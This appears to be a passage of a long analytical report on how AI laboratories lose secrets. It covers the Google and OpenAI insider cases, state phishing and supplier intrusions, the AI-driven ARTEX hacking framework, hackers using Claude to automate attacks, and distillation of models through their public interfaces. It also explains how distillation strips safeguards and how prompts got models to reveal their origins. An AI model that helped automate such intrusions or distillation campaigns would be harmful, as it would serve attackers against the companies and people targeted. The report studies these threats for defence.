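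Chhabria's descriptions of the theft are hard to reconcile. At sentencing he called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* (Atkins, 2026) reports that his ruling twelve days earlier had described it as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Perhaps he thought Ding copied the files persistently but planned poorly for using them. If the ruling's description is right, it is more worrying for Google, because a disorganised thief copied its files for almost a year.

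### The recorder at OpenAI

Alfozan's case has not reached a verdict, so prosecutors' claims about his conduct are still allegations. He is a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who studied computer science and engineering at MIT, interned at Microsoft and other companies, and worked in Silicon Valley for years. OpenAI hired him as an engineer in July 2025. A check of his degree and earlier jobs would probably have raised no concerns.

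On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security staff found a thumb-sized recorder behind a television in an executive meeting room in San Francisco, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man* (2026). The memory card was empty. The room had no camera, so there was no footage of anyone hiding the device, and OpenAI installed a camera afterwards.

Other cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room several times, although he had no authorised access to it. According to 24tv.ua's *В офісі OpenAI знайшли пристрій для підслуховування розмов керівництва*, the company's footage suggested that someone had installed the device on 28 September. Prosecutors say Alfozan returned to check on it on 5 October and that video confirms he was there. RMF24's *Podsłuch w sercu OpenAI. Urządzenie ukryto za telewizorem*, citing the BBC, reports that security staff found a bag elsewhere in the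 building that day with his documents, his wallet and a second, similar recorder.

Investigators also allege that Alfozan used an internal OpenAI tool to look up office locations, meeting-room bookings and executives' meetings, and that he used his wife's account to ask a chatbot about recording devices. OpenAI said it used its own AI to identify him. The company dismissed him and referred the matter to the FBI.

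The Justice Department arrested him on 9 October and charged him with using, or trying to use, an electronic device to intercept oral communications. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of $250,000. To convict him, prosecutors would not have to show that anyone abroad wanted or received the recordings. They have not charged him as a foreign agent, although FBI Director Patel called the case a counterintelligence matter.

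### The case since October

Prosecutors described a much larger operation in a court filing on 23 November, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which relays reporting from the *Financial Times*. They said investigators had found hundreds of audio files, totalling more than 160 hours, on Alfozan's personal laptop. He had allegedly recorded dozens of meetings over three weeks in September, including at least one between OpenAI and representatives of a foreign government that Antena 3 does not identify. Prosecutors also accused him of photographing a confidential document containing the terms of a deal between OpenAI and another company.

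If those allegations are true, the empty memory card did not show whether he had recorded anyone. The recording also cannot have begun on 28 September, because the device was discovered only two days later and 160 hours of audio would not fit into two days. He may have removed and replaced the recorder several times, or used the second one. The total averages more than seven hours a day over the three weeks, including weekends, so some of it may well be silence.

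The filings also describe contacts with the Saudi government. Alfozan repeatedly asked Codex, an OpenAI productivity tool, about OpenAI's meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and with Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. When ministry officials visited OpenAI on 9 September, he looked for information about the visit, and later for internal messages about it. Prosecutors say he was in touch with people from the ministry in August and September, including the minister, Abdullah Alswaha. The *Financial Times* earlier reported that Alswaha attended a round table that Alfozan hosted in San Francisco.

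Alfozan's lawyers say the government has presented no evidence that he acted for Saudi intelligence. They describe him as an overly curious tinkerer with no worse intentions. He pleaded not guilty to all the charges. The original complaint contained only one, so prosecutors may have added others. A court had already refused him bail because the authorities thought he might flee. His lawyers asked for bail again on 20 November, and prosecutors made their new allegations in a response arguing that he should stay in custody. No jury has tested those allegations yet.

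The tinkerer explanation looks weaker if the November allegations are right. Someone who only wanted to test a gadget would not need to record dozens of meetings or photograph a contract. But even then, Alfozan might have wanted inside information to help his own career rather than to spy, since he has spoken of hoping to return to work in the Saudi technology industry. His contact with the minister is also weak evidence of spying. He was OpenAI's only Saudi employee and the Saudi press had praised him as a technology pioneer, so he could easily have met ministers for ordinary reasons. Stronger evidence would be an official's request for recordings, a payment, or a sign that an official received a recording, like the note about four users in the Twitter case. The reports of the filings contain nothing of that kind.

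### How the two cases came to light

Google had a suspect before it knew about most of the theft, while OpenAI found the recorder first and learned later whose it was. Google's monitoring first flagged Ding for an upload that came after the main theft and was apparently smaller. The company discovered the main theft only after it heard about his pitch in Beijing, which gave it a reason to search his history. Before that, for three weeks in December 2023, it had his explanation and a signed statement that he had deleted everything. A manager asked during those weeks whether Ding had stolen Google's trade secrets could honestly have answered that there was no evidence, although the evidence was in Google's own logs.

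At OpenAI, staff found the recorder during what Antena 3 calls a routine check. Some of Alfozan's alleged searches must already have been in the company's records, since he was asking about the ministry's visit in September, but none of the published accounts suggests anyone had questioned him about them. Each search might have looked harmless alone, since an engineer can have good reasons to look up a meeting room, and the only Saudi employee might naturally be curious about a Saudi delegation. The searches became suspicious once staff could connect them with the recorder.

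Chance and carelessness contributed to detection in both cases. Nothing in the indictment suggests that Google would have found Ding's uploads if he had stopped in May 2023 and never pitched a company in public. His search for investors exposed him, and an intelligence officer's recruit would not have needed investors. Any undiscovered thefts at Google are therefore more likely to resemble Ding's first year, when his uploads went unnoticed, than his last month.

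The OpenAI case is less informative because the allegations are unproven. If they are true, Alfozan recorded dozens of meetings before a room search found the device, and the search would have missed it if he had taken it home that day.

The two cases also give some reasons not to assume the worst. Google caught the December upload within six days, and the authorities arrested Alfozan nine days after OpenAI found the recorder. A thief who stays for years has to keep avoiding mistakes, and both men allegedly took risks that a company could notice, Ding by using a second account and Alfozan by returning to the room. But two known cases cannot show what fraction of thefts companies discover, because nobody knows how many thefts there have been. If other laboratories keep logs as detailed as Google's, they could search them for old transfers that nobody questioned at the time. That would probably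 find some thieves like Ding, along with many employees who had innocent reasons, but not anyone who had memorized a method.

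## Theft through networks, suppliers and false identities

Ding worked at Google and Alfozan at OpenAI, so neither had to break in. A foreign service can also reach a company's files over the internet without employing anyone there. If it leaves itself a hidden way back in, it has infiltrated the company even if every employee is loyal. Security firms publish a great deal about such break-ins, mostly at government agencies and other kinds of companies. Few of the published cases involve AI laboratories, although a hacker did read OpenAI's internal messages in 2023.

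### Ways in, and the traces they leave

The simplest way into a network is to sign in as an employee. Intruders steal passwords, buy them from criminals or guess them, and guessing leaves a trail of failed sign-ins. In October 2026 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940, and describes as aligned with the Chinese state, tried to guess the passwords to 327 accounts at eight organisations. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* (2026), Microsoft recorded more than 151,000 failed sign-ins over five days and no successful ones. A sign-in with the right password leaves a single ordinary log entry, which the employer and the company that runs its email can both see. That entry may show an unfamiliar device or a country the employee has never visited, but someone has to check the log to notice it.

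Other intruders use flaws in software. If the software's maker doesn't know about a flaw, no update exists to fix it, and security tools that look for similarities to earlier attacks may miss an attack that uses it. The main sign is unusual behaviour by the affected machine, which only its owner or a hired security firm is likely to see. Intruders are easier to catch afterwards, when they have to move from that machine to the ones that hold something valuable. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) describes a July 2025 intrusion at a European telecommunications organisation, which investigators tied to the Chinese espionage group Salt Typhoon. The intruders got in through a flaw in an access device, and defenders spotted them before they could get further into the network.

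Many intruders do not need an unknown flaw, which is rare. ARTEX, a free program released in July 2026, uses AI models to plan and carry out break-ins. It typically tries known flaws that organisations have not yet fixed, according to Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI*. A state that has an unknown flaw has a reason to save it, because using it risks exposing it. An AI laboratory's model weights may be one of the few commercial targets worth that risk.

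A company's suppliers can give an intruder access to many customers at once. ConnectWise, an IT services company, ran a backup service that customers had allowed into their Microsoft accounts. The hacking group Storm-0940 obtained the service's credentials and tried to use them to enter those accounts, which did not require any customer's employee to sign in. *Chinese-linked hackers use AI to compromise firms globally* (Singh, 2026) reports that the group's wider campaign targeted hundreds of organisations, in industries including semiconductors and technology, and that most attempts failed. Microsoft cautioned that a successful sign-in did not necessarily mean the group had taken data.

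In a customer's own records, such an intruder can look like the backup service operating normally. Microsoft could compare many customers and see a pattern that no single customer could. ConnectWise's chief executive warned that cutting the service's connections would not remove any access the group had already set up inside customers' systems.

Suppliers also include developers of free software. According to the security firm CrowdStrike (2026), a North Korean group tampered with Axios, a free software package (unrelated to the news site) that developers download 100 million times a week. AI laboratories use free packages too, but that alone doesn't show that the malicious version reached one of them.

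Sometimes the only useful records of an intrusion belong to another company. The White House confirmed in December 2024 that Salt Typhoon had breached at least eight US telecommunications providers, where it intercepted calls and texts of particular people in government and politics. If it had intercepted the calls of a laboratory's chief scientist, nothing would have appeared in the laboratory's logs. Cloud customers face a similar problem, because they can investigate only with the records that their provider shares. *Chinese cyber actors impersonate House committee chair*, a briefing from the law firm Paul Hastings, reports that in 2023 hackers linked to China read senior US officials' email by misusing cloud tokens, which are digital proofs that someone has already signed in.

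A deceptive message leaves evidence in the recipient's inbox, and the recipient is often the first person who could notice something wrong. If the message arrives in a private account, the employer may never hear of it.

### TA419 and the AI policy experts

Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) reports on a campaign of deceptive messages. Proofpoint, which sells email security, attributed the campaign to a group it calls TA419 and describes as "China-aligned".

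From 8 July 2026 the group posed as Lynne Parker, who used to help lead the White House's science and technology office, and then as the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker. It invited people to join an AI policy committee or contribute to a Senate report on export controls, neither of which existed. Otto (2026) explains in *AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation* that the first emails contained nothing harmful and seemed meant to build trust. Only people who replied received a link to a fake Microsoft sign-in page.

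The group used the Anthropic disguise earlier, impersonating one employee rather than several researchers. In February it wrote to an analyst at a US think tank as a senior Anthropic employee, under the subject line "Request for Feedback on Military Integration of Claude", according to Help Net Security's *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (2026). The US military's use of Claude was controversial at the time, so an analyst might well have expected such a request.

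Proofpoint told Reuters that the group had targeted fewer than 10 people at a handful of think tanks, universities and law firms. Reuters found one of them, Alex Engler, a former White House official who now runs a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. He told the agency, in a story KSL carried as *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts*, that the invitation from "Parker" felt "slightly, nebulously off", so he checked with others in the field and realised that he was dealing with an impostor. Otto notes that Proofpoint identified no victims and did not say whether the group had got into any account.

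Proofpoint based its attribution on the group's malicious software, the servers and web addresses it used, and its choice of targets, which matched the known interests of Chinese intelligence. Since at least April 2025 the group had also targeted people at American and Japanese think tanks and defence contractors. Proofpoint did not directly link the campaign to the Chinese government. China has repeatedly denied conducting any cyber espionage.

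None of the reported targets worked at an AI laboratory. The headline of Greig (2026), *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments*, names AI firms as targets, but the article describes the targets as experts at universities, think tanks and law firms. The group also did not need to break into Anthropic to use an employee's name. In June, Microsoft's *AI brands as bait* (2026) made the same distinction about a wave of messages and adverts that imitated ChatGPT, Claude and other AI products, explaining that the imitations did not mean anyone had compromised the real services. Proofpoint thought the choice of targets suggested an interest in US policymaking "rather than technology theft alone".

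In an older campaign, in May 2024, a Chinese-speaking group sent malicious emails to fewer than 10 people tied to one "leading U.S.-based artificial intelligence organization", according to Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024). ITPro's *Chinese hackers impersonate leading AI figures to harvest credentials* adds that the targets of this group, which Proofpoint called UNK_SweetSpecter, included OpenAI employees. This is good evidence of an attempted intrusion, but not that it succeeded.

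### CrowdStrike's figures for technology companies

In June 2026 CrowdStrike named China-linked hackers the biggest espionage threat to technology companies. It said they were behind more than 58% of the "state-sponsored targeted intrusions" against the industry between April 2025 and March 2026.

HuffPost Greece's *CrowdStrike* (2026) explains that the industry here includes makers and distributors of computer hardware, IT services, consultancies, semiconductor companies and software in general, and that CrowdStrike named none of the companies attacked. AI laboratories would fall within that industry, and Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work on hostile groups, said that the threat extends to them. But the 58% is compatible with a given laboratory having had no intrusions or several.

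A percentage also doesn't show how many intrusions there were. In a second figure, CrowdStrike attributed 47% of state-sponsored "interactive" intrusions, in which a person operates inside the system, to North Koreans who got remote jobs under false identities. The two figures add up to more than 100%, so CrowdStrike must have counted different sets of intrusions, and a reader cannot use them to rank the two countries.

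CrowdStrike went further in the headline of its press release, claiming that China steals AI capabilities it can't build. But its figures count break-ins, not stolen AI capabilities, and the company makes its money selling protection against hacking groups. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington replied that China "opposes hacking activities", fights them under the law, and rejects "vilification and smears under the pretext of cybersecurity", according to CoinGeek's *Chinese hackers top threat to AI, IP tech firms* (2026).

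### The breaches of US agencies

On 4 December 2026 the *New York Times* reported that hackers tied to China had probably used ARTEX to break into computer systems of several US agencies, including systems used by the CIA and the FBI. Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026), a Reuters summary, attributes the claim to US officials.

The agencies' names make the breaches sound more serious than the known facts do. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* describes the CIA system as unclassified and used to analyse publicly available information, and cites a US official who told the Associated Press that no classified information was involved. Hackers also reportedly breached the FBI's National Crime Information Center and the Department of Agriculture. Investigators had not established whether the hackers obtained anything especially sensitive.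 Officials and experts still thought it unusual for so many break-ins to succeed in different places at once.

Officials became more certain about the culprit over a week or two. In late November TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups are now actively using* still described the intruders at the CIA and two other intelligence agencies as unidentified. Dnews' *NYT*, a Greek summary of the New York Times report, says that the use of ARTEX was among the early clues pointing to China and that officials had since grown more confident. The public accusation came from officials talking to a newspaper. The FBI had issued an alert about ARTEX on 13 November but did not connect the program to the breaches or blame China for them. Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy, called the allegations "politically motivated disinformation".

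None of these systems belonged to an AI laboratory. The *Financial Times* reported on the same day that outside reviewers consider Anthropic and OpenAI vulnerable to state hackers, but the reviewers were assessing the companies' defences, not reporting a break-in. If officials have identified the right culprit, the breaches suggest that Chinese services quickly put a new tool to use against important targets.

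They also suggest which break-ins are discovered. By default, ARTEX does not hide its activity, and its rapid bursts of requests stand out in logs. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre observed that such tools "trade stealth for speed" but warned that later ones might not. An intruder who wants to copy research for years would have good reason to avoid such tools, so a laboratory that has seen no ARTEX attack still has little evidence about whether such an intruder is present.

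### Why attribution is uncertain

Investigators rarely see who carried out a network intrusion, so they compare its tools, servers and targets with those of earlier intrusions. They give a single name to intrusions that look like the work of the same people, then try to establish which country that group works from and whom it serves. Any of these steps can go wrong, and the evidence is usually weaker for the later ones.

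Officials could not tell from the use of ARTEX alone whether a Chinese intelligence service or a thief in another country was behind an attack. A user named Autumn-27 published the tool as a free download with a Chinese-language interface, and withdrew it in October 2026, after others had copied it. By late November researchers had found more than 130 variants, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* (2026). Microsoft has seen Chinese groups, North Korean groups and criminals use it.

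Methods are no more distinctive. Iranian hackers pose as journalists and scholars to approach foreign-policy experts, and North Korean hackers pose as reporters, much as TA419 posed as officials. Targets can be more revealing. Few governments would have wanted to keep up a campaign against American and Japanese defence and policy experts for more than a year, so TA419's choice of targets makes it more likely that China was responsible. Someone who wanted to frame China could choose the same targets, but that would take a lot of work for an uncertain gain.

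Security firms also define the groups differently. Proofpoint divides what others call Mustang Panda into two technically linked groups, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hackers Target European Governments in Espionage Campaigns* (2026). One account describes Storm-3358, one of the groups that use ARTEX, as linked to China, while another describes it as a financially motivated group in Cambodia. Both could be right, because "linked to China" can describe where people come from as well as whom they work for.

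Identifying the group and country behind a theft may not show who, if anyone, ordered it. SecurityWeek reports that the group TA415 operates as a private company in Chengdu that contracts for the Chinese government. Its staff might steal a file because a ministry asked for it or because they hope to sell it to one, and the theft would look the same to the victim's investigators.

When two companies agree on a culprit, they may be relying on the same evidence. ConnectWise blamed a group aligned with the Chinese state, but its chief executive said this assessment drew on Microsoft's analysis as well as the company's own evidence, so it is only partly independent of Microsoft's.

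AI laboratories have begun to attribute cyberattacks themselves. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and that as many as four of the intrusions had succeeded. Claude was the hackers' tool, not their target. According to Mint's *Chinese hackers used Anthropic’s AI to automate cyberattacks*, Anthropic cited the hackers' digital infrastructure and other clues. Anthropic expressed "high confidence" in the attribution, but Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* (2025) noted that independent agencies had not confirmed it. The article also quoted Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, who asked how the company had identified the group. The Chinese embassy called the attribution "unfounded speculation".

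Anthropic could watch that campaign because the hackers were using its model. But Microsoft warned that no single company can see all use of ARTEX, because it works with almost any model, including ones that a hacker can run without supervision (Infobae, *Microsoft alertó que hackers de China y Corea del Norte automatizaron ataques*, 2026).

The wording of an attribution often shows how strong the evidence is. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking hacker whose methods and targets are "consistent with Russian state-nexus espionage", which leaves room for other explanations. Beijing does not make such distinctions when it replies to accusations. In 2023 a Foreign Ministry spokesman answered one by calling the United States the "biggest hacking empire and global cyber thief", as quoted in Mint's *China Is Stealing AI Secrets to Turbocharge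 Spying, U.S. Says*. The United States does spy, as President Trump acknowledged when he played down the agency breaches, but that has no bearing on who was behind those breaches.

A laboratory that finds an intruder it cannot identify should neither assume that a foreign intelligence service is responsible nor rule it out. CrowdStrike found that money was the motive for 65% of interactive intrusions against technology companies. But criminals advertised access to 277 technology organisations over the same period, and a state could buy such access as easily as anyone else.

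### When an intruder and an insider help each other

North Korea's false job applicants are the clearest example of how the two routes combine. Hackers use the access that comes with the job to steal secrets or install malicious software, according to AP's *Microsoft* (2025). If the company later dismisses the worker for poor performance and doesn't examine his computer, the software may remain.

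A recruited employee could help an intruder without copying any files. Much of an intruder's risk comes from searching an unfamiliar network, and the employee could tell the intruder which team holds the valuable files and which alarms people ignore. A check of the employee's own downloads would find nothing.

Stolen email can also help an intelligence officer recruit and protect an insider. It may reveal who has debts or has just missed a promotion, which the officer would otherwise need months of friendly conversation to learn. It may also show whether security staff have begun to suspect the officer's recruit. Hackers could also use an outsider's email account to target a laboratory. TA416, one of the two groups into which Proofpoint divides Mustang Panda, has sent malicious messages from hijacked government and diplomatic accounts, and a laboratory's policy staff would be more likely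 to trust a message from a think tank expert's real address than one from a stranger. Accounts like those TA419 wanted could be used this way, though Proofpoint did not report that the group had done so.

Investigators may struggle to tell whether an employee downloaded files himself or someone else used his password. A guilty employee can claim that a hacker did it. Badge records do not always settle the matter, since an employee can get a colleague to scan his badge, as Ding did. An innocent employee could also lose his job over a stolen password. Neither the Google case nor the OpenAI case, as prosecutors have described them, involved an outside hacker. A company that treats every suspicious login as an outside intrusion could reset a spy's password and keep employing him.

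## Copying models through their public interfaces, and legal ways knowledge moves

A rival can copy part of what a model does through distillation, which means training its own model on the other model's outputs. This does not require recruiting an employee or breaking into a network. US officials usually mean distillation when they accuse Chinese companies of taking American AI on an "industrial scale". Rivals also learn from published papers, openly released models and new hires, and most of that is lawful.

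### How distillation works

The developer starts with its own model, called the student, which has already learned language from a large body of text. The developer picks a skill the student lacks, such as fixing faulty code, and writes prompts that require it. Software can turn one prompt into thousands of variations. The developer sends these prompts to a stronger model, called the teacher, and stores the answers.

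Next it throws out the bad answers. With code, it can run each program and keep the ones that work. It then trains the student on the rest. If x is a prompt and y₁, y₂ and so on are the successive words of the teacher's answer, training reduces the sum

−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the student assigns to each word, given the prompt and the words before it. The sum falls as those probabilities rise. With enough varied examples, the student also answers new prompts of the same kind much as the teacher would.

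Copying a model through its public interface doesn't always take many examples. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them to make 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to train Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Reuters found the paper in a review of more than 300 Chinese documents, reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (The Straits Times).

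A developer can also have the teacher model score several of the student model's answers, then train the student to make the high-scoring ones more likely. A student learns more from the reasoning steps than from the conclusion alone, but companies often hide a model's reasoning from customers, so the developer can instead ask the teacher to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer.

### What it transfers, compared with stolen weights

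Stealing a model's weights yields the whole model, including abilities nobody has thought to test, while distillation yields an imitation, mostly of the skills the distiller asked about. The distiller must already have a capable student model, which takes a lot of computing power to train, and a small student can't absorb everything a large teacher does. The teacher's answers also don't contain its source code, training data or record of failed experiments. Reuters similarly concluded that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced chips.

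Unlike with stolen weights, a model's owner can watch distillation happen and close the accounts involved, but it can't take back answers the distiller has already collected.

Anthropic warns that models copied from its own by distillation are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop the originals from helping someone build a biological weapon. This is plausible, because a developer who asks the original model only about coding collects few examples of refusals. The developer could, however, add its own safeguards.

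### Anthropic's accusations

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek is the best known of the three but accounted for less than 1% of the traffic. In some prompts, DeepSeek allegedly asked Claude for politically safe answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own models to avoid those subjects.

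Anthropic said it had high confidence in each attribution. It compared internet addresses, payment methods and the data attached to requests, and in some cases other companies had seen the same activity. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's activity before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

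Anthropic's claims are specific, but it did not publish the logs, so outsiders can assess its reasoning but not its data. Attribution is also difficult because resellers offer access to Claude in China, where Anthropic doesn't sell it. TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* describes research by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who found services openly reselling access on Taobao, GitHub and Telegram. Anthropic says one such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with requests from unrelated customers. Some of the fraudulent accounts may therefore have served people unconnected to the three developers.

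OpenAI and Google also said in February that others had distilled their models. Lawfare reports that Google cited an attack that sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini models. These claims make it more likely that the practice is real, though all three companies would gain from limits on their Chinese competitors.

Anthropic accused Alibaba in a letter to US senators dated 10 June, which Reuters saw. According to the report on Euronext, Anthropic said that operators affiliated with Alibaba had held more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. That is about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy programmer might make, so Anthropic would have had to link the accounts to notice anything odd. Alibaba did not immediately respond. In April 2025, its researchers had openly described using OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o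 to train smaller Qwen models, which shows that Alibaba distils American models but is not evidence of the fake accounts or the 2026 campaign.

By September, Anthropic was reporting nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Some of the increase since February may reflect better detection, so the increase doesn't show how fast distillation grew.

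### The US government's memorandum and advisory

On 23 April 2026 the White House's science and technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, sent federal agencies memorandum NSTM-4. In it he accused foreign entities, "principally based in China", of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to distil American models. He said the government had evidence, but outsiders could not check it. According to Axios, he said distillation lets foreign companies release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost. He promised that the government would share intelligence with AI companies and look for ways to hold the distillers accountable. The day before the memorandum, a House committee had advanced a bill that would authorise sanctions against distillers, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

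On 22 July, Kratsios made the narrower accusation that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3, using an internal platform that switched between methods of accessing Fable. Anthropic published its safety report on Fable 5 only in June and Moonshot released K3 in July, so if Kratsios is right, Fable's answers probably shaped only the last stage of K3's training. Moonshot said K3's improvements came from changes to its architecture.

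On 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and listing the models each had allegedly distilled. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They also described tactics Anthropic had not mentioned in February. StepFun, for example, allegedly spread its requests across a pool of its employees' accounts.

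SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that, according to the agencies' advisory, distillation contributed to DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models. The agencies listed the source models as several versions of GPT-4 plus GPT-5, Grok 4 and various Claude and Gemini models. Apart from the GPT-4 versions, all of these came out after DeepSeek first released R1 in January 2025, so they could have contributed only to later versions of DeepSeek's models. The agencies also called DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading, because it left out the cost of data obtained by distillation. DeepSeek had itself said that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments.

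The agencies wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that being aware of the campaigns does not mean directing them, and SecureWorld found no direct evidence of state direction in the advisory. A government can know what companies are doing without asking for it or receiving the results. So the advisory does not establish that the distillation was state-linked, let alone that an intelligence service ran it.

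### Replies from China and from American companies

China's Ministry of Commerce responded the next day. According to the translation in The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*, the ministry called the accusation baseless and said distillation is a neutral technique that companies everywhere use. It accused Washington of double standards, saying that American companies extensively distil Chinese models, and objected to American user agreements that exclude whole countries.

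The ministry is right that distillation is ordinary. Anthropic says leading laboratories routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. But the ministry did not say whether the six companies had used false accounts, the more serious part of the charge. It also named no American company that distils Chinese models. Even if some do, many Chinese models are free to download under licences that allow such use, while Anthropic's terms forbid training a competing model without permission.

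Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning credited China's progress to self-reliance and said she had not read the reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). Chinese officials were more flexible in private. A US official told Reuters that regulators who met American counterparts in Chengdu in July defended distillation as standard practice but were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft. They made no concrete commitments.

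Chinese specialists have raised more specific objections. An intellectual property adviser told Caixin Global (2026) that American companies lobby instead of suing because neither American nor Chinese law has a clear, usable definition of distillation. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that distillation was only one cause of the developers' progress, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers instead warned their own field that relying too much on distillation could make developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

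American companies disagree about distillation. On 24 July Nvidia published a letter, which Meta and Microsoft also signed, urging policymakers not to confuse legitimate distillation with taking data without permission.

### What outsiders have found

The Reuters review is the best independent evidence about the practice, because it relies on papers, patents and job notices that Chinese institutions wrote for their own purposes. The review shows that distilling American models has moved from research into ordinary industrial use. It also found that the Chinese government encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but does not instruct companies to distil American models. These documents can't confirm Anthropic's counts of accounts and exchanges.

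The models' own answers are another kind of evidence. According to the Jamestown Foundation, a team led by academics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences used prompts to get past several models' usual descriptions of themselves. Answers from Alibaba's Qwen-Max then identified it as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3's named OpenAI as its creator. Jamestown thinks this supports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's claim that the government has found watermarks from American models in many Chinese ones. The result is suggestive, but people have posted so many chatbot answers online that a developer who trains a model on ordinary web pages will collect some by accident.

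The most informative evidence may be what happened when the American companies began to block distillation. Z.AI planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026 but missed the date. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason, and Reuters reported that the safeguards had slowed Moonshot too. If so, both companies depended on distillation to some extent. The sources are anonymous, though, and new American limits on overseas computing power took effect that same month.

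### Where legal learning becomes theft

Distilling one's own model, or an open one whose licence permits it, is lawful. Distilling Claude to build a competitor breaks Anthropic's terms, and opening accounts under false names to do so may also be fraud. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* therefore oversimplifies when it describes the September accusation as one of illegal distillation, as does Reuters when it states flatly that distillation is not illegal.

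It is harder to say whether distillation is theft of a trade secret. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 counts misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret, but expressly permits reverse engineering, which means studying a product to work out how it was made. A laboratory could argue that the false accounts were misrepresentation, and the distiller could reply that it studied a product on public sale and that an answer given to any paying customer is no secret. Osmonbekov (2026) wrote in June that export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation at scale. The government can also put foreign companies on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to them. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that it had not listed any company for distillation by mid-October. When it listed an Alibaba subsidiary in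 November, it cited the risk of diverted chips.

The law is clearer about other ways of learning from a rival. Anyone may use the ideas in a published paper, except any that a patent covers. One example is the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which Google researchers described in a public paper in 2017. But an employee who publishes a method that his company meant to keep secret breaks his duty to it, and a scientist who passes on an unpublished paper he received for review breaks a similar trust.

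Openly released weights work in much the same way. The developer puts the file online with a licence, and anyone may run it, study it or train it further within the licence's terms. Meta's early Llama licences, for instance, barred people from using the models' outputs to improve competing models. Breaking the terms can lead to a lawsuit.

Knowledge also moves when researchers change jobs. They may take their skill and general experience with them, and California, where many AI laboratories are based, refuses to enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor. They may not take files, and a trade secret is still a trade secret if they have memorized it. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who left Google's self-driving car project and later led similar work at Uber, pleaded guilty in 2020 to stealing a confidential document from Google. The legal boundary is much less clear when no document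 is taken, for example when a researcher advises new colleagues against an experiment because he has already seen it fail elsewhere.

Recruitment programmes involve a government in the same transaction. China's Thousand Talents programme offered scientists abroad money and positions, and joining it was not in itself a crime. In 2021 a jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber of lying to US authorities about his involvement and of tax offences, but prosecutors did not accuse him of passing on secrets. Another jury that year convicted the chemist Xiaorong You of economic espionage. She had stolen formulas for the coatings inside drinks cans, and she and her Chinese business partner had won government money, partly through Thousand Talents, for a company that would use them. Ding's application to a talent programme in Shanghai is therefore a reason to ask what he meant to bring, but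 it does not show what that was.

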